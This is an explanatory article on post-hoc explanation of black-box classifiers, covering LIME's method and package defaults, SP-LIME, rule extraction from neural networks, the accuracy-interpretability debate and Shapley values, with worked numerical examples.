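# Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers: LIME, surveys of explanation methods, and the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability

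## Black-box classifiers and what it means to explain them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. Examples include spam filters and programs that estimate whether a borrower will default, whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Many classifiers are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they work, either because the calculation is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. Post-hoc explanation tries to explain a black box's behaviour after training, using a separate procedure. The best-known procedure is LIME, published in 2016, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one input. Researchers still disagree about how much to rely on these explanations and whether high-stakes decisions need black boxes at all.

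### How developers train and test a classifier

Modern classifiers learn their decision rules from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Developers collect examples with known answers, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and a learning algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs closely match those answers. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, writes each example as a pair (x, y), where x is a list of features (measured properties such as age or income) and y is the class to predict. Training produces a function f whose output f(x) should equal y, including for examples not used in training.

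Classifying new examples correctly is harder than classifying the training examples, because a model could score perfectly on those by storing them. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training and measure accuracy as the share of these for which the prediction matches the true outcome.

The held-out cases usually come from the same pool as the training cases, though, so they share its spurious correlations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class to be predicted, in both the training and validation data. A model that relied on the number would do well on the validation data and then fail on new patients. Much of the demand for explanation comes from cases like this.

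### Readable models and black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines an interpretable model, in the usual case, as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know of the domain. A few families of models are usually called interpretable. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results; logistic regression, the version for classification, turns that sum into a probability. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether an applicant is under 25, until it reaches a leaf that assigns a class. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches determines the prediction. A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with a few two-feature terms,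 so that risk can rise with age up to some point and then level off.

The usual black boxes are larger and more entangled. A random forest pools the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Boosting also combines many trees but grows them in sequence, each one to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. According to Craven, neural networks are hard to read because even those of 1996 had hundreds or thousands of weights, the effect of one feature could depend on the values of others, and a meaningful concept could be spread over many units while each unit played a part in several concepts.

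Rudin distinguishes secrecy from complexity as obstacles to understanding a model. Outsiders at least know the input variables and form of a complicated public model, but they may not even be able to query a proprietary one, however simple its formula. Rudin thinks COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is simple but secret. She also points out that a vendor has a reason to complicate a formula that rivals could otherwise work out. Most post-hoc explanation methods work by querying the model, so they can cope with complexity but fail if the owner refuses queries.

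### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local explanation covers a single prediction. For example, a regulator auditing a credit model wants a global explanation, and an applicant who was refused credit wants a local one. Model-agnostic methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any classifier. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* points out that, by definition, these methods have no access to internals such as weights. Many of them build a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box's outputs, either across all inputs or near one input.

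Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish a surrogate model's accuracy, which measures how well its outputs match the truth, from its fidelity, which measures how well they match the outputs of the black box. Suppose a black box predicts which of 100 released prisoners will be arrested again and is right about 80 of them, an accuracy of 80 per cent. An analyst fits a short rule list as a surrogate, and it gives the same answer as the black box for 90 of the 100, a fidelity of 90 per cent. These two figures do not determine the surrogate's own accuracy, which also depends on how often it is right when the two models disagree. With only two possible answers, one of the models must be right in each disagreement. If the black box is right in six of the ten disagreements and the surrogate in four, the surrogate is right about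 80 − 6 + 4 = 78 people.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the black box actually computes. Matching the black box's answers, however often, does not establish this. Suppose the black box uses only age and criminal history, while the surrogate's main rule refers to race. Rudin, the source of this part of the example, observes that race correlates with age and criminal history in all the recidivism data she has worked with, so a surrogate built on race could imitate the black box quite well. It would still present race as a cause of the prediction, although the black box does not use it. Changing only a person's recorded race could therefore change the surrogate's answer but not the black box's.

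Writers do not always distinguish faithfulness from fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to how the model behaves near the input being explained, but this is a claim about matching outputs, which is fidelity.

### What transparency could mean

"Interpretable" is no better defined. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers used the word as if everyone agreed on its meaning. He distinguished three things people might want when they ask for a transparent model.

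Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the whole model to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

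Lipton disputed the common belief that linear models are readable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of features is easy to write down but impossible to hold in mind. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise argue that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if every weight is visible. Very long rule lists and very deep trees have the same problem, and Lipton thought a compact neural network might be more transparent than any of these. A full tree twelve tests deep has 4,095 internal nodes, too many to survey, but any single prediction takes only twelve tests, so a reader may be able to follow individual predictions without understanding the whole tree.

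Decomposability is fragile too. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of neural networks, and a weight on an engineered feature may mean nothing to a reader. Even a weight on a plain feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Because the model is simple, a reader could easily mistake the sign of that weight for a fact about vaccines.

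Later writers kept the three senses and sometimes made them stricter. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges them as levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This seems too strict, because a linear model with three anonymous features is easy to work through by hand even though nobody can say what its inputs stand for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three senses and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

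A post-hoc explanation may convey something useful about a prediction without showing the mechanism that produced it. Lipton remarks that people are interpretable only in this sense, since the way they make decisions may differ from the way they explain them. He also warns that a method tuned to satisfy its audience could produce plausible but misleading explanations. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that researchers had so far avoided the question of what makes an explanation in words correct.

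### Extracting rules from neural networks

People wanted programs to explain themselves long before LIME. In the 1970s the medical program MYCIN could report which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis, because people had written those rules. Neural networks had no such rules. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed a body of work that tried to extract rules from trained networks, and warned that the networks might never realise their full potential without a way to explain their outputs.

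For a very small network, the extracted rules can be exact. Craven gives the example of a single unit with five yes/no inputs, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and which outputs "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds 9. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the sum is at least 10 regardless of inputs 3 and 4, so "1 and 2 and not 5" is a valid rule. Two more rules, "1 and 3 and not 5" and "1 and 2 and 3", cover all the remaining cases in which the unit outputs "yes".

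Finding rules of this form is difficult because n yes/no features give 3ⁿ possible rules. Each feature can appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent, so twenty features give about 3.5 billion rules. In 1988, Saito and Nakano limited the search to short rules and to combinations that occurred in the training data, so their method sometimes accepted a rule that the network did not obey. Gallant's 1993 method accepted only valid rules, by tracking the range of values that each unit could take as the inputs not mentioned in the rule varied. Thrun also used such ranges in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*.

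Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduces TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a neural network, without looking inside it, and grows a decision tree that imitates its predictions. It first replaces the true label of every training example with the network's prediction. It then expands the node where it estimates the tree's fidelity to the network can increase most. The estimate is the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as the tree deepens, because fewer training examples reach each node. TREPAN adds data by generating random inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to the node and using the network to label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test and stopped at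 15 internal nodes. It draws each feature's value separately, so some generated inputs may combine values that never occur together in practice.

Craven and Shavlik compared the extracted trees with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Extracted tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
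| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. On the promoter data, the extracted tree's accuracy was also higher than its fidelity, meaning that it agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was meant to describe. On the heart-disease data, a tree of about twelve internal nodes came within three points of the network's accuracy, so there was a fairly accurate, readable model that C4.5 had failed to find. However, that data set had only 303 patients, and Craven and Shavlik judged comprehensibility by counting nodes and symbols, without asking anyone to read the trees.

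TREPAN worked much as LIME later did, querying a black box on generated inputs without looking inside it and training a simple model on the answers. But TREPAN tried to explain the whole network with a single tree. Ribeiro and colleagues gave up that aim because they saw making explanations both globally faithful and readable as still a challenge for complex models.

### Where the camps divide

Ribeiro and colleagues favor choosing whichever classifier performs well and explaining it after training, so that people can use their own knowledge to catch faults that accuracy scores miss. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead, because they are usually about as accurate as black boxes and don't need a separate explanation. A third position is that testing a model thoroughly matters more than explaining it or being able to interpret it directly.

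The dispute depends on evidence about three questions. The first is whether readable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) still describes this as a matter of debate. If readable models lose no accuracy, the main reason for using a complex black box disappears. The second is whether post-hoc explanations are true to the model. If they are not, the first position, which relies on them, has little to offer. The third is whether explanations help people to judge a model or to make better decisions with it. If they do not, Rudin's position is also weaker, because a readable model is of little use to people whose decisions do not improve when they read it.

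## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of one input, records what the black box predicts for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, so a doctor can check the list against medical knowledge before acting.

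### Why explain a black box instead of replacing it

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explain the reasoning behind LIME most fully in a position paper from the same year, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They start with accuracy. A model that people can follow has to stay within the limits of human attention, and they doubt that such a model can do well on every task. In deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion, for example, the vocabulary is too large for a short set of rules or a readable decision tree, and words like "not" change the meaning of other words. Images and sound raise the same problem. If a separate procedure supplies the explanation, developers can keep whichever model is most accurate.

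A separate explanation can also use simpler terms than the model does. Many text classifiers turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A linear model trained on embeddings would be as hard to read as the embeddings, but an explanation of the classifier can refer to words. The length of the explanation can suit the reader, too. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. The designer of an interpretable model has to choose the form of the explanation before training, whereas a post-hoc method can give different people different explanations of the same model.

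They also argue that a company can replace its model without its staff having to learn to read a new style of explanation, and that it can compare very different models in the same terms. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a developer choosing between two systems that recommend articles. If explanations show that the more accurate system relies on features of "clickbait", which may drive readers away in the long run, the developer may sensibly choose the other one.

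The position paper accepts that interpretable models are sometimes preferable, such as when a law requires an exact explanation or when interpretability matters much more than accuracy. It also accepts that an interpretable model built on a few carefully engineered features is sometimes as accurate as a black box. Rudin thinks this is usually true for high-stakes decisions, so the disagreement is mainly about how often it happens.

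### What LIME optimises

LIME represents an input x in two ways. The black box receives x in its original form, such as a series of embeddings or a grid of pixels. The explanation uses an interpretable representation x′, a list of ones and zeros that shows which human-readable parts are present. For the message "free prize", x′ is (1, 1), and deleting "prize" changes it to (1, 0).

Let f be the black box, so that f(x) is the probability it gives to the class of interest. If there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately. Let G be a family of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees, that take the ones and zeros as their input. LIME looks for the model g in G that minimises

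L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The loss L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's for inputs near x, so a low loss means high local fidelity. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Reducing one term often increases the other, because a longer explanation can usually match the black box more closely but is harder to read.

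This formula is a general recipe, and Ribeiro and colleagues fill it in with linear models and a weighted squared error:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over altered inputs z, each with its own list of ones and zeros z′. The weight πₓ(z) comes from an exponential kernel, a function that falls smoothly as z moves away from x:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has weight 0.02. With a narrow kernel, only copies with slight alterations affect the explanation.

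The paper sets the penalty Ω to zero if the linear model has at most K non-zero weights and to infinity if it has more. The user chooses K, which limits how many words or image patches the explanation can include.

### How LIME finds the weights

LIME can only query f, so it can't calculate L directly and instead estimates it from samples. For each sample, it chooses at random how many parts of the input to keep, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which ones. It records these choices as a list of ones for the parts kept and zeros for the parts removed. It then turns the list back into a real input, such as a text with some words missing, and gets f's prediction for it. A few thousand samples make up a data set in which the features are the ones and zeros, the labels are f's predictions, and each row has a weight from the kernel.

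The limit of K non-zero weights makes an exact solution impractical. Picking the best 10 words from a text of 100 different words would mean comparing about 17 trillion combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the total absolute size of the weights. A strong enough penalty makes every weight zero, and features enter the model as the penalty weakens. K-Lasso uses this process to select K features. It then discards the Lasso weights, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and refits the selected features by weighted least squares without the penalty.

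### A worked example

Suppose a spam filter gives the message "free prize" a spam probability of 0.9. It gives "free" alone 0.4, "prize" alone 0.3 and an empty message 0.1. There are only four possible versions of this message, so LIME can use each of them once. Let the kernel give them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The best-fitting linear model, with an intercept, is

−0.033 + 0.5 × (1 if "free" is present) + 0.4 × (1 if "prize" is present)

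| Message | Spam filter's output | Weight | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free prize" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.867 |
| "free" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| "prize" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.367 |
| empty | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.033 |

The explanation would therefore show 0.5 for "free" and 0.4 for "prize". The linear model matches the filter fairly well, with a weighted R² (the share of the variation in the filter's outputs that it reproduces) of about 0.95. However, it gives the empty message a negative probability, because a linear model's output isn't limited to between 0 and 1.

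Changing the kernel width changes the coefficients, even for the same filter and message. If all four versions count equally, the coefficients fall to 0.45 and 0.35. As the kernel narrows, they approach 0.6 and 0.5.

The coefficients depend on the weights because the two words interact. Adding "free" raises the filter's output by 0.6 when "prize" is present (from 0.3 to 0.9) but only by 0.3 when it is absent (from 0.1 to 0.4). The linear model has only one coefficient for "free", so it averages the two effects. With the weights in the table, the messages that contain "prize" count twice as much as the corresponding messages without it, and the average is ⅔ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.5. With equal weights, the average is 0.45. A very narrow kernel gives the empty message negligible weight even compared with the one-word messages, so the model fits the other three almost exactly and the coefficient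 approaches 0.6. The same applies to "prize", which adds 0.5 when "free" is present and 0.2 when it is absent.

None of these coefficients is a mistake. A reader who wants to know what would happen if the sender deleted "free" from this message needs 0.6, while one who wants the word's average effect, with or without "prize", needs 0.45. The default explanation gives 0.5, which matches neither value exactly, and it doesn't indicate which of the two effects the number is meant to describe.

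In a real case of the same kind from the position paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", because only the two words together produced the prediction. A reader who knows English can work out that the words act together, but could easily mistake the weights of two medical measurements for separate effects.

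### Text, images and tables

For text, the interpretable parts are the different words in the document. The paper's best-known text example uses 20 newsgroups, a collection of old online discussion posts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a black-box classifier, to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same headers, so the problem could not be detected from the accuracy score.

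LIME can assign weights only to words that are in the text, so its explanations are sometimes empty. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* applies it to a spam filter for YouTube comments. When words were deleted from the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", the filter's spam probability was 0.99 for versions that kept "channel!" and 0.17 for those that did not, and LIME gave all the weight to that word. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", every weight was zero because deleting words never changed the prediction. The filter presumably passed this comment because it contained no suspicious words, but LIME can't show the effect of absent words.

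Changing a single pixel in an image rarely affects the prediction, so LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and hides some of them in each sample. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explain a picture of a tree frog this way in their plain-language introduction, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*. They grey out random sets of superpixels, use Google's Inception neural network to estimate the probability that each altered picture shows a tree frog, fit the weighted linear model, and display only the superpixels with the highest positive weights, which mainly cover the frog's face. The network also gives some probability to "pool table", and the explanation for that class highlights the frog's hands and eyes, which look a little like billiard balls on a green background.

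The 2016 paper covers only text and images, but its authors' package also handles tables, where each row is a case and each column a feature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. It divides each numerical feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature, then draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. Each interpretable feature is 1 if the sampled value falls in the same bin as the original value and 0 otherwise.

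Suppose LIME divides age into four bins (up to 28, 28 to 39, 39 to 54 and over 54) and explains the refusal of a loan to a 30-year-old. The explanation might show a weight of 0.2 towards refusal for "28 < age ≤ 39". This is easier to understand than a weight per year of age, but it compares the applicant's bin with the other three pooled, so it doesn't show whether being older or younger would help the applicant. It also treats ages 29 and 39 as identical, even if the black box does not.

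### How the released package differs from the paper

Most people use LIME through its package, whose default settings differ from the paper in several places. The table draws on the paper, the package's reference documentation, and its source code for tabular data, *lime tabular*.

| Step | 2016 paper | Package default |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing K features | Lasso | Adding the best feature one at a time if K is 6 or less; otherwise the largest weights from a fit on all features |
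| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge regression |
| Kernel | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/2σ²) |
| Distance | Cosine for text, Euclidean for images | Cosine for text and images, Euclidean for tables |
| Kernel width | Cross-validation in the experiments | 25 for text, 0.25 for images, 0.75 × √(number of columns) for tables |
| Samples | 15,000 in the experiments | 5,000 for text and tables, 1,000 for images |
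| Numerical features | Not covered | Four bins per feature |

By default, then, the package uses neither half of K-Lasso, though it still offers Lasso as an option for choosing features. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also gives weighted ridge regression as the default for text. Ridge regression penalizes the squared size of the weights, which shrinks them all towards zero. The package sets this penalty at 1, and its effect depends on the amount of data. In the "free prize" example, with only four rows, it would cut the coefficients from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.17 and 0.13. With a thousand copies of each row, they would be 0.499 and 0.399. The departure from the paper therefore makes little difference in most runs, but it can matter when few samples carry much weight.

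The package also fits an intercept, which the paper's formula for linear explanations leaves out. Without an intercept, the linear model would give the empty message a probability of zero, and the coefficients in the example would be 0.48 and 0.38.

LIME's default kernel widths, 25 for text and 0.25 for images, are equivalent. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out that the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so a width of 25 means 0.25. The cosine distance between a full text and one that keeps a share p of its distinct words is 1 − √p. At the default width, the full text has a weight of 1, and a text that has lost a tenth of its distinct words has a weight of 0.98. The weight is still 0.50 when half the words are gone, though the text may barely make sense, and it falls to 0.14 when three quarters are gone.

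In the two-word message, deleting one word gives a weight of 0.50, the same as in the worked example. Deleting both gives about 0.0003 instead of 0.25. With one copy of each version and no ridge penalty, these weights would put the coefficients very close to 0.6 and 0.5. In an actual run, the number of copies of each version depends on the sampler, and ten copies affect the fit as much as one copy with ten times the weight.

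The package's image code finds superpixels with the quickshift algorithm. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) explains that quickshift groups pixels by both colour and position. The code keeps or hides each superpixel with equal probability, so most samples lose about half the picture. By default, it fills a hidden superpixel with its own average colour instead of grey. A patch of plain sky would look much the same when hidden this way, so LIME could give it almost no weight even if the black box relied on it.

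The default width is least local for tables, where the distance is the square root of the number of features that have moved to a different bin. At that width, a row in which every feature has moved still gets a weight of 0.41, however many columns the table has. Such rows are common, since each feature has only one chance in four of staying in its original bin. With ten features, about one sample in a million would keep every feature in its original bin, and the package draws 5,000. LIME's explanation of a table row is therefore closer to an average over the whole data set than the word "local" suggests.

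Users can turn the bins off, but this doesn't make the samples local. By default, the package then draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution centred on the training data's mean, though users can choose to centre it on the case being explained. Molnar calls the default problematic but sees one advantage in it: distant samples are more likely to produce different predictions that LIME can learn from. He also objects that the sampling ignores correlations between features. It can combine a height of two metres with a weight of forty kilograms, so the explanation depends partly on the black box's predictions for unrealistic cases.

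### Choosing the kernel width

In the "free prize" example, the kernel width changed only the size of the coefficients, but it can also change their sign. If a word raises the spam probability in the full message but lowers it when other words are missing, LIME averages a positive effect with a negative one, and the width determines which is larger. At some width in between, the two cancel and the word appears not to matter. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that coefficients in the table version can vanish in this way for certain widths. Molnar gives a single-feature example in which three widths lead to different conclusions about the feature's effect at the same point.

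Molnar regards the choice of neighbourhood as LIME's biggest problem for tabular data. He knows of no good method for finding the right width and asks where the 0.75 in LIME's default width came from. He can only advise users to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense. This check is weak, because an explanation can make sense to a reader and still misdescribe the model.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of dividing a prediction among features makes assumptions, and that LIME's main assumption is which neighbourhood counts as local. They want researchers to report such choices with the explanation. For LIME, this would mean stating the kernel width and how the samples were drawn, as well as the weights. A user could then at least tell whether two explanations conflict about the model or differ because they are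 based on different choices.

### SP-LIME: from single predictions to the whole model

An explanation of one prediction helps someone decide whether to trust that prediction. Deciding whether to deploy a model is harder, since one reasonable explanation reveals little about thousands of other cases, and nobody has time to read an explanation for each. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose SP-LIME (SP for "submodular pick"), which selects a small set of explanations for a person to read.

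The method first runs LIME on every candidate input and puts the results in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each interpretable feature, such as a word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute size of feature j's weight in the explanation of input i. The method then gives each feature an importance score, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so that features that explain many predictions score highly. Because of the square root, a word that appears in 100 explanations scores only ten times as high as a word that appears in one, if all the weights are equal.

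The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them, with each word counted once. If a person is willing to read B explanations, SP-LIME looks for the set of B explanations with the highest coverage.

Suppose LIME has explained five messages and all the non-zero weights are 1.

| Message | Words in its explanation | Coverage alone | Extra coverage after picking message 2 |
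|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free, prize | 3.41 | 0 |
| 2 | free, prize, click | 4.83 | – |
| 3 | prize, click | 3.41 | 0 |
| 4 | invoice, overdue | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | prize | 2 | 0 |

"Prize" appears in four explanations and has an importance of 2. "Free" and "click" appear in two each and have an importance of 1.41, while "invoice" and "overdue" have an importance of 1. A person with time for two explanations should read those of messages 2 and 4. Messages 1 and 3 each have more coverage than message 4, but they would only repeat words the reader has already seen.

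Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for all large collections. SP-LIME instead uses a greedy method, which picks the explanation with the highest coverage, then keeps adding the one that increases coverage most until it has B explanations. The result always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest possible coverage.

The guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more coverage to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. At any stage, adding all B explanations from the best set would close the gap between the current coverage and the maximum. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/B of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After B picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the original, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 per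 cent.

This guarantee applies only to coverage of the features that LIME has found. If LIME's explanations miss a word that the black box relies on, SP-LIME does not count that word when choosing which explanations to show. The method also needs features that recur across inputs, as words do. A superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version for later work. In their test on text, paid crowd workers chose between classifiers more accurately when they saw explanations selected by SP-LIME than when they saw randomly selected ones.

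Even a good selection of explanations may not explain the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that local explanations can be inconsistent, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently depending on the other features. A person who learns that a filter counts "free" towards spam in one message and against it in the next still can't predict what the filter will do with a third.

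### Limits and running times

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits in the LIME paper. One comes from the interpretable representation. Suppose a model labels photographs "retro" when they have a sepia tone. Hiding any one superpixel leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so no particular superpixel is responsible for the prediction. An explanation made of superpixels can't express that the whole picture is sepia, whatever the kernel width or number of samples. The user would have to suspect already that colour matters and choose a representation that includes it.

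The other limit is that LIME's linear model relies on the black box being roughly linear near the input, even if it is very complicated elsewhere. If the black box's output curves strongly or changes direction within the neighbourhood, no short list of weights will describe it well. A narrower kernel may help, but then fewer samples carry much weight, so chance affects the result more. The LIME paper suggests measuring how closely the linear model matches the black box on the samples and showing the user the result. The package returns this as an R². A low R² can warn of a poor fit, but a high one is less informative, since the "free prize" explanation scored 0.95 while giving neither word the effect that deleting it would have. R² also can't detect a problem like the sepia one if the outputs barely change across the samples, because there is then almost nothing to fit.

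The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the speed of the black box, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, "Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier reported that explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image prediction by the Inception network took about ten minutes. SP-LIME explains every candidate prediction, and the package uses 1,000 candidates by default. At the 2016 speeds, this would have taken up to 50 minutes for the forest and about a week for Inception.

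## Shapley values, rules, counterfactuals and other post-hoc methods

LIME explains a prediction with a list of weights, which doesn't suit every purpose. A refused loan applicant may want to know what to change, and an auditor may want to know how income generally affects a model's predictions. The table gives an example of the output of each main alternative. "Queries" means the method only has to submit inputs to the model and read the outputs.

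| Method | Example of its output | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Low income added 0.2 to this applicant's predicted risk | Queries and sample data |
| Anchors | The model almost always refuses applicants with a credit score of 649 or less | Queries, plus sample data for tables |
| Counterfactuals | This applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 | Queries, though gradients speed up the search |
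| Heat maps | These pixels contributed most to the "tumour" score | The network itself, to compute gradients |
| Partial dependence and accumulated local effects | On average, predicted risk falls as income rises | Queries and sample data |
| Global surrogates | A short decision tree that imitates the whole model | Queries and sample or generated data |

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, the amount each one adds depends on the order in which they join. A member's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. When Shapley values are used to explain a classifier, the features are the members and the predicted probability is the earnings.

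The spam filter in the LIME example gives "free prize" a spam probability of 0.9, "free" alone 0.4, "prize" alone 0.3 and an empty message 0.1. The two words can be added to the empty message in two orders.

| Order | Added by "free" | Added by "prize" |
|---|---|---|
| "free", then "prize" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "prize", then "free" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.8, which is exactly the difference between 0.9 for the full message and 0.1 for the empty one.

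With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the black box's output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all M! feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, since those features can be arranged in |S|! ways and the features after i in (M − |S| − 1)! ways.

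Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. They point out that LIME and several other methods all describe a prediction as a starting value plus a contribution from each feature that is present. They then prove that, once the meaning of "absent" is settled, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

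- Local accuracy: the starting value and the contributions add up to the black box's output for the input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's value doesn't fall.

Shapley's conditions, which Sarpong and Commey set out, help explain why there is only one way to divide the total. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency). Members who always add the same amount get the same share (symmetry), and a member who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy). If two games are added together, each member's shares are added too (additivity).

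The filter's output is 0.1, plus 0.3 if "free" is present, plus 0.2 if "prize" is present, plus 0.3 if both are. The first 0.3 must go to "free" and the 0.2 to "prize", because in each case the other word adds nothing. Symmetry splits the final 0.3 equally. Adding the pieces gives 0.45 for "free" and 0.35 for "prize". The same argument works for any number of features, because every v is a sum of pieces, each added only when all the features in a particular group are present.

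The equal split of the final 0.3 is a convention. Because of it, the two Shapley values alone don't show that deleting "free" would lower the spam probability by 0.6, or even that the words interact.

### Kernel SHAP as a version of LIME

An exact calculation needs the black box's output for every combination of features, which means more than a million combinations for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression can produce the same values. Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's squared error, sets the complexity penalty Ω to zero, and uses this kernel:

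π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of features present in an altered copy, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many features from M. The formula divides by zero when all the features are present or none are. These two inputs are given infinite weight, so the linear model must match the black box exactly on both.

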